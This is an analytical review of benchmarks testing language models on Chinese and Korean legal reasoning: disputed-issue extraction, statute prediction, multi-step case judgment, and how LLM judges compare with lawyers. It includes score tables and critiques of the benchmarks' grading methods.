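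GPT-4 scored 41.65 out of 100 on this task without an example and 46.0 with one. The 2023 models may have struggled partly because some categories overlap. A dispute over who must pay after a car crash, for example, could fit determining liability, dividing liability or bearing liability. The scoring program also searches the model's answer for the names of all 16 categories. If a model explained why it had rejected "breach of contract", the program would count that category as one of its answers.

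*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), another Chinese benchmark, includes an easier task made from the same competition data. It uses only cases with a single disputed issue from the ten most common categories, which left 306 cases. The model answers with the letter assigned to one category. GPT-4 scored 80.50, nearly twice its score on LawBench, and ChatGPT scored 57.16.

A model could also guess some of LAiW's categories from the type of case. One such category is whether a couple's relationship has broken down, and another is whether an employment relationship exists. A model that recognised a divorce case could choose the first without working out what the couple disagreed about. Recognising a loan case wouldn't be enough, because LAiW has separate categories for disputes over whether there was an agreement to borrow and disputes over the amount.

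Xie and colleagues cite a third test, from the 2024 Challenge of AI in Law (CAIL2024), as an example of work limited to a narrow range of causes of action.

In a related task, the model identifies which arguments conflict instead of assigning categories. In LawBench's version, it reads one argument from the claimant and chooses which of five defence arguments responds to it. GPT-4 got 61.2% right, compared with 20% for guessing. *Overview of the CAIL 2023 Argument Mining Track* (2024) describes a competition on this kind of task. A model can do well at this task without being able to state the point on which the two arguments conflict.

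### Reasoning models on the category task

Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, tested nine models on Chinese and English legal tasks. Five were reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The dispute task used 200 items from LAIC2021. Each model received the parties' claims and defences with a numbered list of issue categories, and answered with one or more numbers. One model's reasoning refers to category 118, so the list was much longer than LawBench's.

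| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 45.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 42.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 40.00% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 39.78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 39.17% |
| GPT-4o | General | 34.71% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 34.25% |
| GLM-zero-preview | Reasoning | 28.93% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 27.75% |

The best score on this task was lower than the best score on any of the other ten Chinese datasets in the study. Six of the nine models scored lower on reciting articles of law than on this task, but the two tasks used different measures, so the scores are hard to compare. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

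Reasoning did not clearly help, as reasoning models took both the top two and the bottom two places. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company, by only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance with 200 items. R1's lead over V3 was much larger on reciting articles, at almost 20 points.

Yu and colleagues examined 30 cases that R1 got wrong. In 67% of them, its answer was completely wrong. One cause was a lack of legal knowledge. For example, when a couple disputed an equal division of their common property, the gold label included two issues, how to divide the property and whether it was common property. R1's reasoning mentioned the second issue but excluded it on the grounds that the nature of the property was not in dispute.

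Another cause was overlap between categories in the list. In one case, a spouse argued that a loan was fictitious, or else was the other spouse's personal debt. R1 chose "determination of joint debt of husband and wife", but the gold label was the category for claims about joint debt and debts during the marriage. A lawyer would probably accept either, but R1 got no credit because the scoring only compares category numbers. At least some of the answers scored as completely wrong are therefore reasonable, though the analysis doesn't show how many.

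### How lawyers wrote LexIssue's labels

LexIssue has models write the issues in their own words. Xie and colleagues randomly chose 450 first-instance Chinese civil cases and set 20 aside to develop their methods. The remaining 430 cover ten groups of causes of action.

The input is a claim form and a defence form, which GPT-4o rebuilt from the judgment. For each disputed issue, the model being tested writes a short description and assigns a category with up to three levels.

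The first level separates issues of law, issues of fact, mixed issues and procedural issues. For issues of law and mixed issues, the second level gives the issue's role in the case: an element of the claim (a condition the claimant must meet), a legal effect (what follows if the conditions are met) or a defence. The third level is more specific. In the freezer case, causation and fault are elements of the claim, while whether the defendant is liable is a legal effect. A time limit for suing would be a defence. The distinction matters in practice because the claimant usually has to prove the elements and the defendant usually has to raise the defences.

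Two legal experts with postgraduate law degrees wrote the labels. They first practised on the 20 reserved cases and discussed their disagreements. Each then labelled 235 cases, including 40 that both labelled. Their agreement on those 40, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.687. In the study by Floro and colleagues, the two French lawyers had a kappa of 0.33, but they worked on pairs chosen to be hard. Xie and colleagues don't say whether the 0.687 measures agreement on which issues exist, on their categories, or on both.

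The models saw only the rebuilt claims and defences, while the experts also read the facts the court had found, its reasoning and the final judgment. The experts could therefore check which disagreements the court treated as important, which makes their labels more reliable as a record of what the case was about. But it also means the labels partly reflect hindsight.

A model can therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to its legal ability. If the judge questioned the validity of a contract on their own initiative, the experts might list it as an issue even though nothing in the pleadings suggested it. If the court dismissed a claim as late without considering anything else, the experts might leave out issues that a careful lawyer would have prepared. The experts had to support each issue with evidence from the case, but that evidence could come from the court's reasoning or the parties'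 arguments, so the rule doesn't determine what they would list in either situation.

A simple way to measure the effect would be to give other lawyers only the claims and defences and score their lists in the same way. Without this comparison, nobody knows how close to 1 a very good lawyer would score.

Expert labels of this kind also take a long time to produce. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark of Singapore law, estimated that manual labelling would take four to five hours per judgment. It used a language model to extract the issues, and experts checked a sample. This method can cover many more cases, but most of the labels are then a model's interpretation that no expert has checked.

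### When two descriptions mean the same issue

The easiest way to match a model's list of disputed issues to the experts' list is to count the words they share. ROUGE-1, a simpler relative of the ROUGE-L measure used in PROSLEX and LawBench, counts the words two texts share, regardless of order. Its F1 version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts.

Consider two pairs of descriptions from the freezer case.

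| Pair | First description | Second description | Same issue? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Did the defect in the freezer cause the claimant's loss? | Is there a causal link between the product's failure and the buyer's damage? | Yes | 4/23 = 0.17 |
| B | Was the defendant at fault for the loss caused by the freezer? | Is the defendant liable for the loss caused by the freezer? | No | 18/23 = 0.78 |

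Both descriptions in pair A concern causation, but the only word they share is "the". The descriptions in pair B share nine words but concern different questions. A supplier can be liable without being at fault, so a court could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Any cut-off on word overlap low enough to accept pair A would therefore also accept pair B.

Embeddings are a partial improvement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can learn that "cause" and "causal link" are related, which helps with pair A. But both descriptions in pair B are about a defendant, a freezer and a loss, and the legal difference between them depends on one or two words, so their embeddings are likely to be close as well.

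Xie and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, the open model Qwen-3.5-27B, in two stages. For each issue $p_i$ that the tested model wrote, the judge first finds the most similar issue in the gold label, $g^*(p_i)$. It then gives the pair a score $s_i$ from 0 to 10, using a rubric written by legal experts. If several of the model's issues point to the same gold issue, only the one with the highest score stays. The pair counts as a match if

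$$s_i > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen on separate cases. Xie and colleagues do not give its value. If the model wrote $m$ issues, the gold label has $n$, and $k$ pairs match, precision is $k/m$ and recall is $k/n$, so

$$F1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

Under this formula, a model scores lower if it divides the issues differently from the gold list, even when it identifies everything in dispute. The freezer case has four gold issues: defect, causation, fault and liability. A model that merges causation and liability into one question writes three issues and can match at most three, for an F1 of 6/7, or 0.86. A model that finds all four but splits the defect into two questions gets 8/9, or 0.89.

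The one-to-one rule can also lose a valid match. If two of the model's issues are closest to the same gold issue, the judge drops the weaker one, even if it would have been an acceptable match for another gold issue.

The rubric first compares the type of issue, then the details:

| Relationship between the two issues | Score range |
|---|---|
| One is procedural, the other is not | 0–1 |
| One is factual, the other legal, and they are not closely connected | 2–3 |
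| Both are factual | 4–10, depending on overlap |
| Both are legal, but of different types (element, effect or defence) | 4–6 |
| Both are legal and of the same type, but about different points | 5–8 |
| Both are legal, of the same type and about the same point | 8–10 |

The judge then makes small adjustments, such as taking off half a point for each redundant part. Pair A would score close to 10. Pair B compares an element of the claim (fault) with a legal effect (liability). The rubric treats these as mutually exclusive, and the pair would score 4.5.

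The rubric can be strict. In the example given to the judge, the gold issue is whether the claimant was working for the two defendants as an unpaid helper. The model's version is whether the accident happened while the claimant was helping to haul sand or while they were all collecting reeds. Under the rubric, this is a background fact and scores 2 out of 10. But that fact might well decide whether the claimant was a helper, and some lawyers would give the model's version partial credit.

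### How well the judge agrees with lawyers

Xie and colleagues compared the three methods with decisions by legal experts. Agreement in the last column is Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Finds the right gold issue | Decides correctly whether it matches | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B as judge | 96.5% | 85.2% | 0.668 |
| Embeddings (gte-large-zh) | 87.0% | 66.5% | 0.254 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 87.0% | 63.5% | 0.178 |

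All three methods are fairly good at finding the closest gold issue, which is not surprising when a case has only about three to choose from. They differ in how well they determine whether the closest one is really the same issue. Word overlap and embeddings do only a little better than chance at this, as one would expect from the pairs in the freezer case.

Xie and colleagues describe two sets of expert decisions, one covering 103 issues from 20 cases, which they used to choose the judge, and a separate set of 230. The percentages in the table probably come from the larger set, because they correspond to whole numbers out of 230 but not out of 103. On that set, the judge got 34 of the 230 possible matches wrong.

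An error rate of 15% is acceptable for telling a strong model from a weak one, but it is a problem when comparing models with similar scores, particularly if the errors are not random. For example, a judge that was too strict about issues phrased as facts would consistently lower the scores of models that often phrase them that way.

### LexIssue scores

Xie and colleagues tested eight models on writing the issues, each with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the task. The second also defined disputed issues, explained the categories and gave instructions for reasoning through a lawsuit. The third added retrieved examples of typical issues.

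| Model | Task only | Longer legal prompt | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.594 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.450 | 0.445 | 0.457 |
| LegalOne-R1 | 0.417 | 0.403 | 0.424 |
| DISC-LawLLM | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.400 |

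A model that writes three issues for a case with three issues and gets two right has an F1 of 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash does slightly better than that on average. The last two models were trained specifically for law and did worse than general models of similar size. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were part of LexPilot, were not included.

The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 is large (0.159), and the cause is unclear. GPT-5.2 may miss more issues, or it may write a longer list with finer distinctions than the experts made. Separate precision and recall scores would help to distinguish these explanations, but Xie and colleagues report only F1.

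The longer legal prompt, which explained the task in more detail, lowered every model's score on writing issues. Scores fell by 0.022 on average, and GPT-5.2's fell the most (0.067). One possible reason is that a general definition of disputed issues leads models to list everything that fits it, including points the experts left out.

Retrieval raised every model's score, by 0.033 on average. The researchers built a collection of 441 typical issues for 27 causes of action, using legal publications and 100 court decisions for each cause. For each test case, a program selected the five entries from the same cause of action that best matched the parties' arguments and added them to the prompt. GPT-5.2 gained the most (0.092), and Gemini 3 Flash, which had the least room to improve, gained 0.014.

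Xie and colleagues conclude that outside legal knowledge is very helpful for this task. The entries may also help by showing a model how finely to divide a case, if the gold issues are written in a similar style, because legal experts wrote the collection in a uniform style and at a consistent level of detail. Retrieving entries from a different cause of action could separate the two effects, since those entries would show the style without the relevant law.

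The models did much worse at assigning categories. The next table shows short-prompt results only for issues that the judge had matched to a gold issue, so it excludes errors in finding issues.

| Model | All three levels | First two levels | First level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.550 | 0.709 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.851 |
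| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.421 | 0.653 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.326 | 0.658 | 0.838 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.310 | 0.583 | 0.908 |
| LegalOne-R1 | 0.266 | 0.561 | 0.908 |
| DISC-LawLLM | 0.119 | 0.220 | 0.932 |

The high scores for the first level are limited evidence that a model can classify issues, because the experts classified 80.5% of all issues as issues of law. A model that always gave that answer would be right about four times in five. The second and third levels are a better test, where even the best model's score falls to 0.550. A model can therefore write the issue "did the claimant sue too late?" and still fail to classify it as a defence.

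Some of these errors may come from unfamiliarity with the category scheme, which the short prompt did not explain. The longer prompt explained it, but two models did worse with that prompt on the full task, where a model must both find an issue and classify it. GPT-5.2's score on all three levels fell from 0.185 to 0.133, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.357 to 0.292.

The scores for the full task are also lower than expected from the two tables. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.542 for finding issues and 0.971 for the first level of the matched issues. Multiplying these gives about 0.53, but the published score is 0.346. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the way the scores are weighted across categories might account for part of it.

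## Statutes and issues as steps in deciding a whole case

The tests described so far mostly score statutes and disputed issues separately. A court needs both to decide a case, and one affects the other. In the freezer case, a judge who overlooks the dispute about causation may never look for the rule on causation, and may then make the seller pay for a loss that the defect didn't cause. Three benchmarks from 2026 test these tasks as parts of a whole case. JurisBench takes a model through a Chinese civil case in nine steps, LEGIT turns Korean judgments into trees of issues, and ChJGBench scores statutes and issues from the same generated judgment.

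### Supplied steps and unassisted chains

Researchers can test a step in the middle of a case in two ways. If they give the model the correct answers to all the earlier steps, a low score can only come from the step itself. If the model instead works from its own earlier answers, mistakes in those answers can also lower the score. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of those mistakes, as long as the cases and the grading stay the same.

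Even without such harm, small error rates compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases.

The share of cases with no mistakes can't show whether mistakes spread, though. Until a model makes its first mistake, its own answers match the correct ones, so its inputs are the same in both tests. To find out whether mistakes spread, researchers have to let the model continue after a mistake and compare the later scores.

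Some systems stop early when the law allows it. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a program for criminal cases that checks in turn for an offence, unlawfulness and culpability, and acquits as soon as one is missing. But if the program wrongly finds no offence, it acquits a guilty person, and no later step can correct the error.

### JurisBench: a traffic accident case in nine steps

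JurisBench's main test consists of 1,000 claims arising from road accidents. Chen and colleagues started with 64,504 documents from 2024 or later, kept the 3,204 that had every part they needed, and drew 1,000 of these at random. They kept 4.97% of the documents; the published figure of 5.23% is the ratio of usable documents to unusable ones. Disputed issues were the part most often missing, and could not be reliably extracted from 86% of the documents.

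The researchers graded each case by its parties, claims and disputes, and by the length and structure of the court's reasoning and result. This produced 394 simple, 394 intermediate and 212 complex cases. The nine steps fall into four phases:

| Phase | What the model produces | New input in this phase | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause of action | Legal type of the claim | Case details, claimant's arguments | Correct if among the top three guesses |
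| 2. Disputed issues | List of issues | Defendant's arguments, cause of action | Similarity in meaning |
| 3. Reasoning | Relevant facts | Facts found by the court | Similarity in meaning |
| | Names of the laws | | F1 |
| | Articles | | F1 |
| | Written reasoning | | Similarity in meaning |
| 4. Result | Amounts owed | The court's reasoning | Correct if within 10% |
| | Decision on each request | | Similarity in meaning |
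| | Court that would hear an appeal | | Exact match |

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with embeddings and an LLM judge. They first tested ten models on the simple cases, giving each model the correct earlier steps. The last column is the product of all nine scores.

| Model | Disputed issues | Law | Article | Decision on requests | Product of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
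| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.684 | 0.689 | 0.535 | 0.693 | 7.93% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.798 | 0.602 | 0.336 | 0.710 | 4.95% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 0.679 | 0.502 | 0.387 | 0.700 | 3.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.711 | 0.561 | 0.355 | 0.661 | 3.42% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.738 | 0.604 | 0.383 | 0.776 | 3.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.683 | 0.564 | 0.344 | 0.480 | 1.59% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.427 | 0.807 | 0.84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.709 | 0.542 | 0.083 | 0.681 | 0.79% |
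| Grok 4 | 0.681 | 0.347 | 0.224 | 0.711 | 0.69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.782 | 0.413 | 0.051 | 0.604 | 0.39% |

Nine of the ten models scored lowest on naming the article, out of nine steps. Llama was second best at identifying the issues and last at naming the articles. The low article scores are surprising because every case involves the same kind of dispute, so the same few articles probably recur. A classifier trained on a few thousand of these judgments would probably do much better, as trained classifiers did on Chinese criminal cases.

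The exception is Kimi K2, whose weakest step was the cause of action, at 0.117. The correct answer to that step is the same in all 1,000 cases, and Kimi did well on most of the later steps, so its answers may have failed to match the expected format or wording. Without that step, the product of its scores would be 7.2%, second only to Gemini's.

Chen and colleagues also tested causes of action more broadly, on 2,820 cases covering 282 types of claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.713 when the prompt included a list of the possible causes and 0.343 when it didn't. No other model scored above 0.07 without the list. As with article numbers, the models were much better at choosing the right label than at recalling it.

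### Fluent reasoning and harder cases

All ten models scored between 0.909 and 0.930 on the written reasoning, including those that almost never named the right article. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 0.919 on the reasoning and 0.083 on the articles. Because the reasoning scores are so close together, they are little help in judging the quality of the models' legal reasoning.

A second measure supports this suspicion. Student annotators marked the important terms in each judgment, such as article numbers, legal concepts and amounts of money, and the researchers counted how many appeared in a model's answer. On this measure, the reasoning scores fell to between 0.088 and 0.286. Counting terms underrates answers that express the right idea in other words, so the true quality is probably somewhere between what the two measures suggest.

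Chen and colleagues had judicial professionals check the automatic grading, but only for disputed issues. Five people rated the models' answers to each of five cases. The study describes their ratings as highly consistent with the automatic scores but gives no agreement statistic.

Harder cases did not consistently lower the scores. Qwen's product was 4.95% on simple cases, 7.50% on intermediate ones and 8.26% on complex ones. Most of this increase came from naming the appeal court, where its score rose from 0.660 to 0.943. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra parties and evidence tire a human judge but only give a language model more text to read. However, Gemini's article score fell from 0.564 on intermediate cases to 0.223 on complex ones, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

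### The full chain in JurisBench

Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct then went through the steps without being given the correct answers. If a model scored zero at any step, the case ended at that step.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Product with correct steps supplied | 7.93% | 4.95% |
| Average product in the full chain, surviving cases only | 7.22% | 5.12% |

Gemini's product barely fell and Qwen's rose slightly, so these numbers don't show the catastrophic cascade of errors that Chen and colleagues describe. But the second row leaves out every case that ended early, so the results for all cases must be worse. The size of the difference depends on the share of cases that didn't end early, which the study doesn't report.

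The product is also easy to misread as the share of cases a model decides correctly. A model that scored 0.75 on each of the nine steps would have a product of 7.5%, even though it did not score especially low on any of them.

The study also reports where the models first scored zero:

| Step | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of action | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Disputed issues | 50.6% | 23.0% |
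| Relevant facts | 17.6% | 37.4% |
| Articles | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Appeal court | 13.9% | 22.5% |
| Other steps | 13.0% | 7.2% |

Articles had the lowest scores in the earlier test but rarely ended a case. One reason is that a model scores zero on articles only if it gets every one wrong, so naming one of four correctly is enough to continue. Another is that many cases had already ended before this step.

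The failures on disputed issues are hard to reconcile with the earlier test. Gemini averaged 0.684 on issues when it had the correct cause of action, so at most 31.6% of its answers could have scored zero. It had almost the same input in the full chain, since it rarely failed on the cause of action, yet Chen and colleagues say that 50.6% of its cases ended at this step. The results for relevant facts show a similar mismatch. The full chain may have used stricter grading, in which case earlier mistakes did not cause some of the apparent loss.

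A more basic problem with treating this as evidence that errors spread is that, according to the published design, the list of disputed issues isn't part of the input to the later steps. The stopping rule ends a case after a bad list, whether or not that list would have led the model to the wrong law. The experiment shows that models often fail completely at some step, but to show that one failure causes another, the researchers would have to pass the wrong list to the later steps and let the case continue.

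### LEGIT: judgments as trees of issues

LEGIT, the dataset in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, contains 24,406 judgments from South Korean district courts, 300 of them for testing. About 73% are civil cases and the rest are administrative. The model reads the facts and what the claimant asks for, then reasons through the case and predicts the court's order.

To grade the reasoning, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each judgment into a tree. The root holds the claim and the court's order. Each branch holds an issue, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion, and may divide into smaller issues. An LLM judge then uses the tree as a rubric, deciding for each issue whether the model's answer covered it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion. The researchers checked and corrected the test cases by hand.

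In one case, a man was found dead with a rice cake in his mouth, and the beneficiaries of his insurance claimed 54 million won. The tree has three issues below the root:

- Issue 1 is whether the insurer had to pay. The court said no.
- Issue 1.1, which falls under issue 1, is whether the death was a sudden and fortuitous accident. The court said yes.
- Issue 1.2, also under issue 1, is whether he choked to death, which would make the cause external. The court found this insufficiently proven, and so dismissed the claim.

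The score has a maximum of 10 points. With $N$ issues below the root, it is

$$S = 5a + \frac{2}{N}\,c + \frac{3}{N}\,r$$

where $a$ is 1 if the predicted order is correct and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of issues covered, and $r$ is the number covered and decided correctly. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the court will dismiss the insurance claim, and covers and correctly decides issues 1 and 1.2 but never mentions issue 1.1. Then

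$$S = 5 + \frac{2}{3} \times 2 + \frac{3}{3} \times 2 = 5 + 1.33 + 2 = 8.33$$

The study's own figure prints 8.67 for this example because it gives 1.67 points for coverage instead of 1.33.

The rubric is most useful when two models get the order wrong for different reasons. In another case, a company owed a builder 78 million won. The company was already insolvent when it agreed with its landlord to set off the rent it owed against money the landlord had promised it. The builder asked the court to cancel this agreement and make the landlord pay the debt. The court cancelled the agreement but refused to order payment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE 3.5 32B, a Korean model, both predicted that the landlord would have to pay, so ordinary judgment prediction would give them both zero. But Gemini covered six of the seven issues and decided four correctly, for a score of 3.43. EXAONE covered four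 and decided one correctly, which gives 1.57 under the formula, although the figure shows 1.29.

The rubric can also be generous. A model gets 5 points for guessing the final order correctly without giving reasons, or for deciding every issue correctly but getting the final order wrong.

### What LEGIT includes and leaves out

Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted LEGIT's facts from the whole judgment, under instructions to leave out claims and speculation. The researchers checked 50 training examples and found that 10% of the fact descriptions contained non-neutral statements. This is a possible source of leakage, though the test cases had a further check.

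The dataset leaves out cases where the judge has discretion over the outcome, so that each case has only one correct order. The researchers removed all criminal cases and any judgment containing any of four terms, including "compensation for damages" and "negligence rate". This makes grading more reliable, but it excludes a large and important part of a court's work. The filter would probably remove almost all the road accident cases from a Korean version of JurisBench.

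### How well LLM judges agree with lawyers

Two groups of Korean lawyers, seven people in total, graded model answers to 44 of the test cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the difference expected by chance. The two groups of lawyers had an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges had alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while smaller open models did much worse, some below 0.2.

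The 0.87 applies to the total score, and half of that depends on the order, which is relatively easy to check. Agreement on individual issues was lower. For each issue, a rater chose between "not covered", "covered but wrong" and "covered and correct". With one side's choices as the gold labels, the macro-F1 was 0.71 between the two groups of lawyers and 0.62 between lawyers and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The LLM judge was usually too lenient, accepting a related legal concept as if it were the same one, so the published model scores are probably a little too high.

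Dividing the grading into issues still made the judges agree more. Agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.82 with the issue rubric, compared with 0.26 when each gave a single grade from 0 to 10 with the full judgment available.

### LEGIT scores and errors within the tree

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models with 5.71 out of 10, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash (5.56), Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.45), Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.40) and o3 (5.36). Differences this small mean little with 300 test cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded all the answers, including its own. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored lowest with 4.02. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

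GPT-4.1 predicted the correct order in about 55% of cases. It covered 71% of the issues and decided 52% of all issues correctly, or nearly three quarters of those it covered. Unlike in JurisBench, scores fell as cases became harder, perhaps because LEGIT defines difficulty by the number of issues.

The tree also shows how a mistake on a small issue relates to the larger issue above it. The researchers sorted issues the models had covered by how the models had handled the issues directly below them.

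| Model | Larger issue correct, no smaller issues covered | Larger issue correct, at least one smaller issue wrong | Larger issue correct, all covered smaller issues correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 34% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 29% | 91% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 46% | 21% | 88% |

Deciding a smaller issue wrongly was associated with worse results than ignoring the smaller issues. In the insurance case, o3 inferred from a paramedic's notes that the man had choked, and so wrongly predicted that the insurer had to pay. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B made the same wrong prediction without addressing whether the cause was external.

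This is better evidence of errors spreading than JurisBench's chain, because the models continued after their mistakes. But it is still only a correlation, since difficult facts can cause mistakes on both issues, and a model that settles early on making the insurer pay may then generate a finding that the man choked to support that outcome. An experiment could separate these explanations by inserting a wrong conclusion on one issue and checking whether the model's order changes.

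### Retrieval and reinforcement learning

The researchers tried to improve the scores with retrieval and reinforcement learning. For retrieval, they collected the statutes and precedents cited in all the judgments and had a search program add ten of them to each prompt. As an ideal case, they gave the model the authorities the court had cited. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each training case, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used the LEGIT score as the reward and tried this method only on Gemma 3 4B.

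| Model and method | Order (of 5) | Issues covered (of 2) | Issues correct (of 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.74 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 5.71 |
| With keyword search | 2.92 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 6.11 |
| With the court's citations | 3.29 | 1.68 | 2.02 | 6.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| With keyword search | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 |
| With the court's citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |
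| After reinforcement learning | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |

Keyword search raised both models' totals by 0.40, even though it found only about 4% of the authorities the court had cited. The researchers suggest that seeing any legal text may prompt a model to reason more like a lawyer. The search may also have found other authorities for the same rule. The researchers had counted at least 25 Supreme Court cases that courts cite for one point about fraudulent transfers, while any single judgment cites only one or two. LEGIT doesn't score citations because many different cases can support the same point.

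The results with the court's own citations are relevant to statute prediction because they show roughly what would happen if a model could name every authority perfectly before it started to reason. GPT-4.1 would get the order right in about 66% of cases instead of 55%, which is a real improvement but would still leave about a third of the orders wrong. The gain may overstate the value of knowing the law, because the list of authorities a court cited hints at which arguments the court found important.

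Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised the share of cases in which Gemma predicted the right order from 36% to 52%, but the model covered fewer issues. The researchers think it learned to avoid uncertain issues because mistakes on them led to the wrong order, even though the scoring formula still gives coverage points for an issue the model gets wrong. This could be a bad trade for a lawyer, since uncertain issues are often the ones that most need attention. Still, rewarding the reasoning worked better than rewarding only the correct order, which produced a total score of 4.31 and a lower score on the order.

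### ChJGBench: statutes and issues from one judgment

Hu and colleagues give a model three examples and then have it write the reasoning and order in a single answer, so its earlier mistakes can affect the rest of the answer, as in a full chain. They do not include a comparison version that supplies the correct steps. Of the 3,462 judgments, 1,650 are civil, 1,022 are criminal and 790 are administrative.

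Statutes must match exactly, down to the article. The language model Qwen3-Plus extracts one list of disputed issues from the generated judgment and another from the real one. It then labels each pair of issues across the two lists equivalent (1 point), partially equivalent (0.5) or not equivalent (0). A program finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, $W$. The score is LexIssue's F1 with $W$ in place of the number of matches, or $2W/(m+n)$ for lists of $m$ and $n$ issues.

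For example, if the real judgment has three issues and the model wrote four, with two equivalent pairs and one partial pair, $W$ is 2.5 and the score is 5/7, or 0.71. LexIssue's method would give no credit for a partial match below its threshold. It can also lose a valid match when two issues could be paired with the same issue, which choosing the best overall matching avoids.

On 50 pairs of issues, Qwen3-Plus had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 with the majority view of three legal professionals. This check covers the matching but not how the program divides a judgment into issues. A separate test of extraction found 99.4% accuracy, but the program had to copy specific answers from a text, which is much easier than listing what a case is about.

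| Model | Criminal: statutes | Criminal: issues | Civil: statutes | Civil: issues | Administrative: statutes | Administrative: issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.746 | 0.823 | 0.595 | 0.812 | 0.578 | 0.789 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.642 | 0.786 | 0.465 | 0.761 | 0.516 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.677 | 0.812 | 0.442 | 0.814 | 0.563 | 0.798 |
| LegalOne | 0.718 | 0.802 | 0.424 | 0.741 | 0.379 | 0.724 |
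| Grok 4 | 0.610 | 0.824 | 0.397 | 0.818 | 0.544 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.687 | 0.814 | 0.232 | 0.821 | 0.542 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.643 | 0.797 | 0.216 | 0.826 | 0.429 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.504 | 0.702 | 0.173 | 0.745 | 0.257 | 0.691 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | 0.393 | 0.493 | 0.079 | 0.622 | 0.115 | 0.532 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.761 | 0.336 | 0.773 | 0.436 | 0.742 |

The type of case strongly affects how well models predict statutes but hardly affects how well they extract issues. Hu and colleagues suggest that criminal judgments are more alike in structure and reasoning than civil ones. Changes in the law may also have lowered the statute scores in civil cases. China's Civil Code replaced the separate laws on contracts, torts and marriage in 2021, midway through the period the judgments cover. A model that cites the Civil Code in a case decided under the old Contract Law gets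 no credit, even if the rule is the same.

In criminal cases, eight of the nine models scored at least 0.96 on predicting the charge, but their statute scores ranged from 0.504 to 0.746. Each charge has its own article, so most of the statute errors probably involve other provisions. In a burglary case that Hu and colleagues reproduce, the court cited the article on theft, two other articles of the Criminal Law (64 and 67) and two articles of an official interpretation on theft. A model that named only the theft article would have an F1 of 0.33 if all five articles count toward the score.

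The same case shows why the researchers score each part separately. A generated judgment convicted the man of fraud instead of theft and cited the fraud article, but its ROUGE-L overlap with the real judgment was 0.70, because much of the wording in Chinese judgments is standard.

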